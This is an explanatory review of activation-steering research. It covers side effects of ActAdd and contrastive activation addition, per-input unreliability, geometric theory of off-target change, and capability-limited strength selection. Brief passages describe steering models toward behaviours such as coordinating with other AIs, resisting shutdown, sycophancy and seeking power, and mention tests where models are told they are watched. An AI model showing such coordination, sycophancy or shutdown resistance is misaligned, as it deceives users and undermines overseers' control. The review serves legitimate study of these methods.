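For their main test of side effects, Turner and colleagues took 300,000 web documents, half of which contained at least one of nine words such as "bride" and "honeymoon". They steered GPT-2 XL at layer 16 by adding its activations for "weddings" minus those for a space, at a strength of 1. Steering reduced perplexity on wedding-related sentences to 0.875 times the unsteered level and left it almost unchanged on unrelated sentences, at 0.994 times. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave ratios of 0.890 and 1.132. Steering therefore helped the model predict wedding-related sentences about as much as the prompt did, without making it worse at predicting unrelated ones.

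That is good evidence that the vector did no general damage, but perplexity on unrelated text is a poor test of whether the model now brings up weddings where they don't belong. A reader made this point in the discussion under *ActAdd Steering Language Models without Optimization*, an online summary of the experiments. Perplexity depends only on the probability of the word that actually comes next, and in a text about plumbing that word is almost never related to weddings.

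Suppose that on unrelated text the unsteered model gives wedding words a combined probability of 0.001 at each token, and steering raises this to 0.005. The other words then share 0.995 instead of 0.999, so each loses about 0.4% of its probability, and perplexity rises by only 0.4%. But if the model writes 40 tokens at these probabilities, the chance that at least one is a wedding word rises from 4% to 18%. A user would notice that increase, though it would barely show on a perplexity chart.

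Averaging also lets gains cancel losses. Documents were classed as "unrelated" only because they lacked the nine listed words, so some may have mentioned husbands or ceremonies. Better predictions on those documents could hide worse ones elsewhere. KL divergence would not have this problem, because it increases when predictions change in either direction.

Turner and colleagues did find one side effect, which they could not explain. The steered model became worse at predicting null characters, which are invisible symbols left over in some web pages. They had removed runs of these characters from the test documents, so the perplexity figures don't include this effect. Few users would care about null characters, but the result shows that a wedding vector can affect predictions unrelated to weddings.

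The next test measured the effect of steering on individual tokens in 500 of the documents, which contained about 500,000 tokens. Steering raised the average log-probability of "bride" by 1.62, making it five times as likely. "Wedding" and "weddings" became nearly three times as likely. Two of the ten largest increases were for tokens unrelated to weddings, "OG" and "08". The largest decreases were smaller, at about 30% for "Image", and also included "BP", "Apple", "journalists", "defense" and "Russian". Turner and colleagues saw no common theme among the tokens that became less likely, although many of them would be common in news articles. The test recorded each token's probability only where that token occurred, so it shows that the model predicted "bride" better where it was correct, but not how often the model predicted "bride" where it was wrong.

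In the best-known result, over 90% of steered completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Each figure comes from 200 completions of 40 tokens, and a completion counted as a success if it contained at least one of nine wedding-related words. All completions continued the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", which the researchers picked because it gave the model an opening to bring up weddings. The success rate does not measure whether the rest of the text made sense.

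The 90% success rate and the 0.994 perplexity result also come from different steering setups. Success peaked with the vector added at layer 6 and declined at later layers, while the perplexity test used layer 16. Readers therefore can't combine the two figures to work out how much side effect comes with a given amount of steering.

Weddings also seem to have been an easy topic. In a test of other single-word topics, GPT-3.5 judged whether completions of "Did you know that" were about the topic. Steering at a strength of 2 raised the share of on-topic completions by 5 to 20 percentage points, except for "art", where it had no effect.

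### The knowledge test

To test whether the wedding vector affected the model's general knowledge, Turner and colleagues used ConceptNet, a set of 29,774 sentences with the last word missing. For example, "A salad spinner is used to remove" should end with "water". They measured how often the right answer was among the model's top K guesses, with and without the vector, for a range of values of K. The results were almost the same, and Turner and colleagues describe the effect as negligible.

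The test used enough sentences that a large loss of knowledge would have been visible. But it used only single-token answers, so it measures one prediction per sentence and can't detect output that starts well and then drifts. It would also miss changes that cancel out, such as 500 answers becoming right while 500 others become wrong. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine reasoning.

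The larger problem is that this test covered only GPT-2 XL with the wedding vector, not the newer models with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, where side effects were visible in other measures.

The original experiments compared the anger vector with random vectors of the same length, and the anger vector changed the model's next-token probabilities less. The researchers took this as a sign that it was better targeted. But the comparison used a strength of 1, a tenth of the strength used to produce angry text.

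### Toxicity and sentiment

In the toxicity test, OPT (a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta) and Llama 3 8B continued 1,000 prompts that tend to produce offensive text. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation. Disfluency is the perplexity of the continuation under a separate GPT-3 model, and relevance measures how similar in meaning the continuation is to the prompt. In the sentiment test, the models were meant to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment, and success is the share of continuations that a classifier labelled with that sentiment.

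| Model and task | On-target measure | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, less toxic | Toxicity 0.134 → 0.112 | 8.9 → 13.8 | 0.369 → 0.329 |
| Llama 3, less toxic | Toxicity 0.114 → 0.108 | 6.3 → 6.7 | 0.391 → 0.365 |
| OPT, positive to negative | Success 0.175 → 0.432 | 8.95 → 24.2 | 0.430 → 0.387 |
| OPT, negative to positive | Success 0.445 → 0.564 | 9.38 → 20.95 | 0.423 → 0.363 |
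| Llama 3, positive to negative | Success 0.138 → 0.268 | 5.8 → 8.6 | 0.437 → 0.354 |
| Llama 3, negative to positive | Success 0.417 → 0.669 | 6.09 → 15.2 | 0.426 → 0.275 |

ActAdd's results on OPT and Llama 3 are hard to reconcile with the claim that it preserves off-target performance. On OPT, toxicity fell by 16%, but disfluency rose by 55% and relevance fell by 11%. On Llama 3, the side effects were small, with disfluency up 6% and relevance down 7%, but toxicity fell by only 5%.

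The sentiment results suggest that Llama 3 showed little damage in the toxicity test because the vector had so little effect there. When steering raised Llama 3's success at turning negative reviews positive by 25 points, disfluency rose by a factor of 2.5 and relevance fell by a third. OPT's success at turning positive reviews negative rose by 26 points, and its disfluency rose by a factor of 2.7.

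Some of this decline in fluency and relevance is unavoidable, as Turner and colleagues point out. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is, so a review that starts by attacking a film and ends by praising it will have higher perplexity however well the model writes. Relevance also falls, because a polite continuation of an abusive comment will resemble it less. The disfluency figures therefore mix the intended change with real damage, and separating the two would require people or a judge model to read the text.

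Turner and colleagues also reported that ActAdd produced far more fluent text than rival methods, some of which had disfluency scores above 50. But they took many of those scores from earlier papers, which had used different sampling settings. Their own runs restricted the model to its most likely words, which makes any text less surprising, so it is fairer to compare ActAdd with their own unsteered models.

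A vector meant to reduce toxicity can also change sentiment, depending on the examples used to make it. Jorgensen and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small away from toxic text with several vectors, including ActAdd's "Love" minus "Hate". One of their own vectors, made from loving text, reduced toxicity the most but also made the output more positive. Another, made from ordinary non-toxic comments, reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive. The second is more selective for a user who wants civil but critical answers. Jorgensen and colleagues tuned every method for the lowest toxicity and did not report fluency, so the results don't show how either vector affected readability.

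### Contrastive activation addition

A vector computed from one pair of prompts reflects every difference between them. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling, frequency and the phrases they usually appear in. Averaging over many pairs should cancel the differences that vary at random and keep the one that all pairs share. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition (CAA), which is based on this idea. Later papers often cite the paper as Rimsky and colleagues, because the conference version lists the first author under that name.

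Each pair consists of two copies of the same multiple-choice question, one ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. For example, a question might ask the model to speak in more slang, with (A) for agreeing and (B) for refusing. The steering vector is the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the answer letter.

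ActAdd adds its vector to the activations at the start of the prompt, while CAA adds its vector at every position after the prompt and so directly affects each word of the answer.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat. The behaviours were coordinating with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting changes to its goals), hallucination, myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later), survival instinct, sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and refusal. They used 290 to 1,000 pairs for each vector and 50 questions for each test, and measured the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. To check for side effects, they cut MMLU questions down to two options and measured the average probability of the correct one.

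The table compares the two sets of results for the 13-billion-parameter model. Each cell gives the scores with the vector subtracted, with no steering and with the vector added, at a strength of 1.

| Behaviour | Behaviour score (−1 / 0 / +1) | MMLU (−1 / 0 / +1) |
|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.62 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 0.59 / 0.63 / 0.64 |
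| Hallucination | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 0.57 / 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.63 / 0.65 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.63 / 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.63 / 0.64 |
| Refusal | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.64 / 0.63 / 0.59 |

(The name of the survival instinct vector is misleading. In the published examples, adding it makes the model more willing to be switched off.)

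Panickssery and colleagues conclude that CAA does not significantly affect MMLU performance. That is fair for adding most of the vectors, but less so for subtracting them. The unsteered model scores only 0.13 above the 0.5 expected from guessing between two options. Subtracting the hallucination vector, as a developer would to reduce hallucination, lowers the score by 0.06, almost half of that margin. The test used only 570 questions, and because the score is an average probability, a drop may reflect less confidence rather than more wrong answers. Still, six of the seven vectors lowered the score when subtracted, while the refusal vector lowered it when added. One possible explanation is that the vectors share a component unrelated to their labels, such as the model's willingness to commit to an answer.

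The on-target results do not fully match the paper's summary that CAA consistently steers all seven behaviours. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy on the multiple-choice questions, from 0.63 to 0.60. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered sycophancy from 0.69 to 0.62.

The results differed for written answers. GPT-4 scored the smaller model's answers from 0 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they showed. Adding the corresponding vector raised the score from 0.58 to 1.26 for sycophancy, from 1.65 to 4.38 for myopic reward and from 2.82 to 4.70 for corrigibility. Refusal scored 4.62 both without steering and with the vector added, and 4.60 with it subtracted. A vector can therefore change multiple-choice answers without changing written ones, or the reverse.

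Larger steering strengths made the written answers worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers. Panickssery and colleagues therefore used only strengths at which the text still read well, but published no quality scores for them.

They also ran one test of whether steering a behaviour changes a related one. They predicted that a more sycophantic model would repeat more popular misconceptions, and it did. On a two-option version of TruthfulQA, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the larger model's score from 0.60 to 0.57, and subtracting it raised the score to 0.62. Scores in some categories changed much more. On questions about misinformation, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.57 with the vector added and rose to 0.84 with it subtracted. On questions about religion, subtracting the vector instead lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.66.

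### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can also backfire on individual inputs even when its average on-target effect is positive. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers on each of ten questions. A steering vector raises the desired answer's score relative to the other by 3 on seven questions and lowers it by 2 on the remaining three. After softmax, the probability of the desired answer is 95% on the seven questions and 12% on the three. The average rises from 50% to 70%, even though the model is now much less likely to give the desired answer on three of the ten questions.

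Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to examine this input by input. They built CAA vectors for 40 datasets covering personality traits, political and religious views, and behaviours linked to risks from AI, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They tested the vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the difference in score between the two answers. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question. The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets nearly half were negative.

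Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst. They also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with or without instructions and worked examples. All seven had a positive average effect, but each shifted the model the wrong way on between 29% and 43% of questions.

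These percentages count any movement in the wrong direction, however small, and many such movements would not change the model's answer. A vector with no effect on a behaviour would push about half the questions each way by chance, so a figure of 50% means that the vector doesn't steer, not that it does harm half the time. Figures between 0 and 50% are more worrying, because in those cases the vector seems to work.

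Part of the variation comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues balanced the desired answers evenly between A and B, and between "Yes" and "No", but the vectors still worked better for one letter or word than for the other. Which letter worked better depended on the dataset, while "Yes" usually worked better than "No". These two factors explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little in others. If a corrigibility vector is partly a vector for saying "Yes", it could also change the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions.

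A more general cause is that CAA, like ITI, adds the same vector for every prompt. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as one of CAA's main limitations. If one prompt puts the model at 4 on the refusal direction and another puts it at −2, adding 3 moves them to 7 and 1, so the strength setting alone doesn't determine how much the steered model refuses.

It is possible to predict which behaviours will respond badly. Braun and colleagues compared the activation difference of each training pair with the average difference. Where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, steering had a larger effect and fewer questions moved the wrong way. A second predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector:

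d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two groups along the vector, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.4, d′ is 5 and the groups hardly overlap. If both standard deviations are 2 instead, d′ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. A developer can compute both predictors from the training pairs before steering. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer study of the same data, that a single straight direction is too simple to represent many of these behaviours.

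The datasets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 were mostly easy in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so switching models would not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues also added instructions such as "You believe you are being watched by humans" to the prompt and reused vectors they had made without them. Most vectors that had worked still did, but the effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. It tended to weaken most where the new instruction had changed the unsteered model's behaviour most, which is a drawback for a method meant to make models do things they don't normally do.

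## Theory: why moving along one direction changes other outputs

Even when a steering vector moves every input the intended way, it can change outputs unrelated to its target. One cause is a badly made vector, such as a "truthful" direction that partly represents denial. Park and colleagues (ICML 2026) traced another cause to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. This cause would remain even with a perfect probe. Their mathematics covers only the last step, from the final activation to the next token. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends it to the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

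### Measuring a concept and changing it

A model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. It scores a token by multiplying the final activation by that token's output vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results. A linear probe computes a score from the activation in much the same way, using its own weights.

All the activations that give a linear probe the same reading lie on a flat surface. Raising the reading means moving to any point on a parallel surface, and adding the probe's weights to the activation takes the shortest route there. That route is the least disruptive one only if a step of a given length changes the model's output by the same amount in every direction. Park and colleagues call this assumption Euclidean geometry and see little reason to expect it to hold. They propose measuring distance by how much the output probabilities change.

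### Father, mother and friend

Suppose a user wants to steer a model from male to female words after "He is my". "Father" and "mother" form a pair that differs only in the target concept, while "friend" is neutral. Park and colleagues split the model's prediction into two distributions:

- The concept distribution is the split within pairs. If "father" has a probability of 0.6 and "mother" 0.2, it is 75% male and 25% female.
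- The off-target distribution counts each pair as one item, such as "parent", and lists its total probability alongside that of every neutral token.

Off-target KL is the KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering. An ideal edit moves probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves off-target KL at zero.

In this small example, activations have two coordinates and the vocabulary has three tokens. The output vectors are (−1, 1) for "father", (1, 1) for "mother" and (0, 0) for "friend". At the activation (−1, 0), the tokens' scores are 1, −1 and 0, in that order. The score of "mother" minus that of "father" is always twice the activation's first coordinate, so a perfect probe for this concept has weights (2, 0). Adding these weights to the activation increases its first coordinate.

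| Activation | Father | Mother | Friend | Off-target KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0), unsteered | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | – |
| (0, 0), straight to the right | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.019 |
| (0, 0.434), right and up | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.245 | 0 |

Both edits make "father" and "mother" equally likely, but the straight one also makes "friend" more likely, even though the score of "friend" stays at zero. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, then divides by the sum of the results. When the score of "father" falls from 1 to 0, its exponential drops from 2.72 to 1. When the score of "mother" rises from −1 to 0, its exponential grows only from 0.37 to 1. The pair's total therefore falls, which gives "friend" a larger share of the probability. The other edit also moves up by 0.434, which raises the scores of both family words enough to restore their total.

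The size of the off-target effect depends on the steering strength. If the user keeps steering to (1, 0), "mother" reaches 0.665, "friend" falls back to 0.245 and off-target KL returns to zero. Past that point, "friend" becomes less likely than it was at the start.

Halfway between any two activations, each token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends. For the activations (−1, 0) and (1, 0), "father" and "mother" each have probability 0.665 at one end and 0.090 at the other, while "friend" has 0.245 at both. All three geometric means are 0.245, so each token has a probability of one third at the midpoint. Ordinary averages would give 0.378, 0.378 and 0.245, which are the probabilities at (0, 0.434). A geometric mean favours outputs that are plausible at both ends. In an image-retrieval model, Park and colleagues found that the point halfway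 between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favoured pictures of a black-and-white dog.

Probability also leaked to other words in Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model. In one sentence about what taxpayers pay "to build and", the most likely next words were verbs such as "maintain" and "operate". Steering in a straight line towards "maintains" and "operates" gave much of the probability to the unrelated word "to" partway along.

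### The dual-steering theorem

Every activation has an average output vector, which is the mean of the token vectors weighted by their probabilities. In the example, this average is (−0.575, 0.755) at (−1, 0) and (0, 0.755) at (0, 0.434). The two averages differ only in the first coordinate, which is the probe's direction. Dual steering therefore adds the probe's weights to the average output vector, then searches for the activation that produces the new average. In this example, the average's second coordinate equals the combined probability of "father" and "mother", so the probability of "friend" doesn't change when that coordinate is held fixed.

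Park and colleagues' theorem has three conditions:

1. The probe is exact. At every activation λ, the probability of the target concept is σ(β · λ + b), where β is the probe's weights and b a constant.
2. Among all activations with the desired probe reading, there is one whose output distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original.
3. At the starting activation and at every activation with the desired reading, all pairs split in the same proportion. If "father" and "mother" split 88 to 12, so must "uncle" and "aunt".

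Under the first two conditions, dual steering finds the activation that changes the whole output distribution least. If the third condition also holds, this activation has the lowest off-target KL of any activation with the same reading.

The proof rests on splitting the total:

total KL = (starting probability of all pairs) × (KL of the concept distribution) + off-target KL

Every edit that reaches the desired reading produces the same concept distribution, so the first term, the concept's KL, is the same for all of them. The edit with the lowest total KL therefore also has the lowest off-target KL. In the example, the straight edit has a total KL of 0.2662, of which 0.2476 comes from the concept and 0.0186 from everything else. The dual edit's total is 0.2476, all of it from the concept.

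Real models don't meet these conditions exactly. A model may well give "father" nine times the probability of "mother" but "king" only three times the probability of "queen". Park and colleagues also found that activations produced by dual steering usually gave the target concept a lower probability than ordinary activations with the same probe reading, so the reading alone did not determine the concept's probability. Another problem arises when the model puts nearly all the probability on a few words. If those words are "father" and "uncle", no small change to the activation moves the average output vector towards "mother". Their program avoids this by first spreading the probability more widely, a step the theorem does not cover.

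In their tests, dual steering still generally preserved the off-target distribution better than straight steering when both gave the target concept the same probability. The tests covered three verb endings and English-to-French translation in Gemma, and colours, shapes and objects in the image model. But straight steering also did well on several concepts when the direction was a difference of means between activations. For those concepts, the combined probability of the pairs stayed nearly constant, so little probability moved to neutral words, although the ranking of off-target words could still change.

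That exception matters because inference-time intervention (ITI) and contrastive activation addition both add differences of means. The objection to adding a probe to an activation applies most directly to the probe-weight version of ITI, which Li and colleagues tried and rejected.

### Carrying the cost back to the middle layers

An edit at a middle layer passes through all the later layers before it reaches softmax, and they may amplify it in some directions and shrink it in others. FishBack measures this with a matrix called the Jacobian, J, which lists how much each coordinate of the final activation changes for a small change in each coordinate of the edited one. A second matrix, H, holds the covariance of the output vectors under the model's current probabilities, and determines how much a small change in the final activation alters the output. Together they give the approximate cost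 of a small edit δ:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

If H weights all directions equally and the later layers leave one coordinate unchanged but multiply another by 10, an edit along the second coordinate produces 100 times as much KL divergence as an edit of the same length along the first.

Wang and colleagues look for the cheapest edit that raises the probe's reading by a chosen amount ρ. If β is the probe at the final layer, q = Jᵀβ is the direction at the middle layer in which its reading rises fastest. The cheapest edit is

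δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

If steps of the same length were penalized equally in every direction, G would be the identity matrix I, and the formula would reduce to ρq/|q|², the step along q used in straight steering.

The three-token example has no later layers, so G equals H. The flat formula gives the step (1, 0), and FishBack's gives (1, 0.76). Taking the FishBack step all at once lands too high, at (0, 0.76), where the probability of "friend" has dropped to 0.189 and off-target KL is 0.009. That is half the off-target KL of the flat formula's step, but it isn't zero because FishBack's formula is exact only for very small edits. FishBack therefore takes 30 small steps and updates its estimates as it goes.

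The measured effect of a shift on the output varied widely with the shift's direction. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 coordinates, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of 18 directions at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the figure was between three and six out of 4,096, though the approximation used for these models covered at most 50 directions. Moving along most directions hardly affects the next token, which would explain why Li and colleagues' large random shifts had so little effect. It also means that a steering vector can point well away from the best direction and do little harm, as long as the error lies in directions to which the output is insensitive.

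Park and colleagues' output-layer matrix must be carried back through the layers before it is used at a middle layer. When Wang and colleagues used it at middle layers without this adjustment, off-target KL was no lower than with straight steering on the two larger models, and higher at three of four layers in GPT-2 Small.

### Off-target KL at the same concept change

Wang and colleagues tested three changes of verb form: "run" to "runs", "running" and "ran". They steered each context until the new form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the combined probability of the old and new forms, and compared two methods only where both reached the same level.

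The table gives each method's off-target KL divided by FishBack's, for the median case. A value of 2 means the method causes twice as much off-target change as FishBack for the same change in the verb.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Inference-time intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
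| Best existing method for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| FishBack with G = I | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

For contrastive activation addition (CAA), the ratios imply that in the median case 30% of off-target KL was avoidable on GPT-2 Small, 55% on Llama and 44% on Qwen. But a user of CAA couldn't avoid it just by choosing a better vector, because CAA and ITI reuse one vector in every context. FishBack computes a new direction for each context, which takes more than 300 partial runs of an 8-billion-parameter model for a single prediction.

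The bottom row separates the effect of the geometry from this advantage, because the G = I version also adapts to each context. The geometry alone accounts for a modest ratio of 1.30 on GPT-2 Small and for higher ratios on the larger models. Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed vector made from examples has two disadvantages, since it assumes flat geometry and also misses the ideal direction. Their formula doesn't require this, because a difference of means could happen to lie closer to the ideal direction than q does. On Qwen, CAA has a lower ratio than the G = I version (1.77 against 2.45), though on different cases.

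The number of cases varies because some methods often failed to reach the required levels. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, activation addition reached 12.7% of its targets, CAA 66.7% and FishBack all of them. The ratio for activation addition therefore covers only the few cases where it worked. Dividing one row of the table by another wouldn't compare those two methods fairly, because each was compared with FishBack on its own set of cases. The ratios are also relative to FishBack, the researchers' own method, and don't show whether the off-target change was large enough for a user to notice.

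The results for the larger models leave out the deepest layer tested, about three quarters of the way through each model. At that layer, only one of 18 comparisons on Llama and two of 18 on Qwen significantly favoured FishBack. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the directions there being more alike in how much they change the model's outputs, which leaves less for the method to correct. This explanation fits Qwen better than Llama. In Llama, the ratio between the most and least disruptive directions was almost the same at layer 16 (about 4,000) as at layer 24, the deepest tested (about 3,900), yet ten of 18 comparisons at layer 16 were significant.

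FishBack's off-target KL is narrower than Park and colleagues' because it drops all the verb forms in the pairs and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. In the three-token example, only "friend" would remain, with a probability of 1 before and after steering, so the measure would miss the leak. Wang and colleagues say the exclusion hardly matters because the concept tokens carry little of the probability in their test contexts. But they chose contexts where the three most likely tokens were all verb forms from the pairs, with a combined probability of at least 70%. Their measure therefore covers at most 30% of the probability and cannot detect a general shift from verbs to other words.

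### Truthfulness and sentiment

Verb endings suit this theory unusually well because a single token determines the ending and every word has an obvious counterpart. Truthfulness has no such pairs. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used broader concepts to test the related prediction that the direction that best detects a concept differs from the one that best changes it.

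They built a series of directions running from a probe-like one to the difference of means. The formula is

w = (Σ + kI)⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the difference of means, Σ the covariance of activations within each class, and k a number that controls how much the covariance counts. For the four truthful and false examples used earlier to compare a probe with a difference of means, w points along the probe's direction, (1, 1), when k is near zero. As k grows, w turns through (2, 1) towards (1, 0), the direction of the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker compared these directions at equal KL divergence on neutral sentences, a kind of matching that some controlled tests of capability loss also use.

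On Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, the best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the difference of means. Directions closer to the difference of means worked better for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did, with the same side effect.

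The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% better than the difference of means. Most of that gain disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker made the probe and steering texts match. Their results support steering with differences of means, at least for truthfulness. However, Sadeghi and Becker didn't test FishBack's formula, and equal KL on neutral sentences doesn't guarantee equal disruption of other abilities, such as arithmetic.

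### Avoidable change and what lies outside the theory

In this theory, off-target change is avoidable if another edit would produce the same concept change with less off-target change. The straight route's leak to "friend" is entirely avoidable. At a middle layer, even the best edit may disturb other tokens, and only the disturbance beyond that minimum is avoidable. The change in the concept distribution is the purpose of the edit, so it does not count as a side effect.

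The theory leaves the choice of target to the user. If a truthfulness probe also responds to negation, an edit that follows the theory exactly will produce more negation, and that increase will count as part of the target.

The theory also concerns one token at a time, while users read whole answers. The KL divergence for a text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a divergence of 0.019 per token adds up to 1.9 over 100 tokens. Each changed word also alters the context for the next. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated an edit's direct effect on the current token from its indirect effect through later text. They proved that, for texts of a fixed length, the indirect effect becomes negligible as the edit gets weaker, so minimising the divergence token by token is then nearly right. They give no guarantee for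 strong edits, and activation addition can be a strong edit because it can largely overwrite the activation it changes.

Their experiments do support the general point that a vector's direction matters as well as its length. They optimised vectors for a small model's final activations on 100 prompts to raise a reward model's score, with and without a penalty based on H. The penalty made the vectors 28% shorter but cut KL divergence by 71%, and the reward was slightly higher. If KL had been proportional to the square of the length, it would have fallen by about 49%.

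Steering can still change a behaviour when the steering vector is perpendicular to that behaviour's vector. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) subtracted from the target behaviour's vector, at every layer, the part that pointed along another behaviour's vector. Steering still produced the untargeted behaviour, at rates of up to 80%. The three-token example shows how this can happen. Moving right changes the balance of "father" and "mother", and moving up makes both more likely relative to "friend". These directions are perpendicular, yet moving right from (−1, 0) makes "friend" more likely. The cosine similarity between two vectors therefore does not reliably predict side effects.

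Next-token probabilities may be the wrong thing to preserve. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) defines damage inside the model, as the expected squared change along the directions of all other meaningful features. This definition can count a change to stored information even if it has not yet affected a word. If those features pointed evenly in all directions, the shortest edit would also be the least damaging, and flat geometry would be correct. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes an alternative that penalizes leaving the region where a model's activations naturally occur. Under that measure, ITI's shift of 15 standard deviations would incur a large penalty even if the next token stayed the same.

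## Controlled tests of capability loss as steering gets stronger

Users need to know how strongly they can steer a model before it loses abilities they care about. Raj measured this in November 2026 with contrastive activation addition (CAA) on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The original CAA experiments had checked general capability only with a simplified MMLU test. Raj took seven behaviours from those experiments and steered each one up and down in every model, which gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

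### Choosing a strength under a capability limit

Raj's protocol keeps the choice of an edit separate from its final test:

1. Build a steering vector at every layer from one set of examples.
2. Choose the layer on behaviour alone, with a second set of examples. Raj scanned all layers at strengths of −1 and 1, then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around the best one. The winner was the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions.
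3. At that layer, measure accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most sensible ending for a passage), with about 1,500 questions from each. Discard every strength that breaks the capability limit, and keep the remaining one with the largest behavioural gain. If no strength is both useful and allowed, leave the model unsteered.
4. Freeze the vector, layer and strength, and test them on new questions. An edit that fails gets no second try.

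The behavioural gain is the change in the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, with changes in the intended direction counted as positive. Raj applies the capability limit to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. On all three benchmarks, this lower end must be no worse than −1, −3 or −5 percentage points, depending on the limit. Raj calls the largest gains available within each limit the behaviour-capability frontier.

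These invented numbers show how the rule works for one behaviour:

| Strength | Behavioural gain | Largest measured loss (points) | Lowest lower end (points) | Limits it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.9 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.9 | −2.3 | 3 and 5 |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 2.2 | −4.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 3.6 | −6.0 | None |

The protocol would pick a strength of 0.5 under the one-point limit, 1 under the three-point limit and 1.5 under the five-point limit.

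An edit can fail the one-point limit without lowering accuracy. Suppose steering changes 80 of 1,500 answers, 40 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. The measured change is zero, but the interval runs from −1.2 to 1.2 points, so the edit fails. An edit with no net effect on accuracy can change at most about 58 answers (4%) and still pass the one-point limit, compared with more than 500 under the three-point limit. Raj accepts that poor results under the one-point limit may partly reflect these cautious bounds rather than real damage.

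### How many edits survive new questions

A frozen edit passes if its behavioural gain on new questions is reliably above zero and it still meets the same capability limit on new benchmark questions.

| Limit (points) | Combinations with an allowed edit | Behavioural gain confirmed | Capability limit met again | Survived both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
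| 5 | 56 of 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages make the one-point limit look better than it is, because they leave out the 32 combinations with no usable edit. Steering survived in 16% of all 56 combinations at the one-point limit, 71% at three points and 77% at five.

Across the 109 distinct edits that Raj froze, the average behavioural gain was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. Most failures under the one-point limit came from the capability test. Some of these failures are to be expected, because the protocol picks the most effective edit that fits under the limit, and that edit will often be close to the limit. An edit that only just passed the first time has roughly an even chance of failing on new questions, even if its true effect is the same. A failure therefore means that the test could not confirm the edit was safe, and does not prove that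 the edit did more damage than the limit allows.

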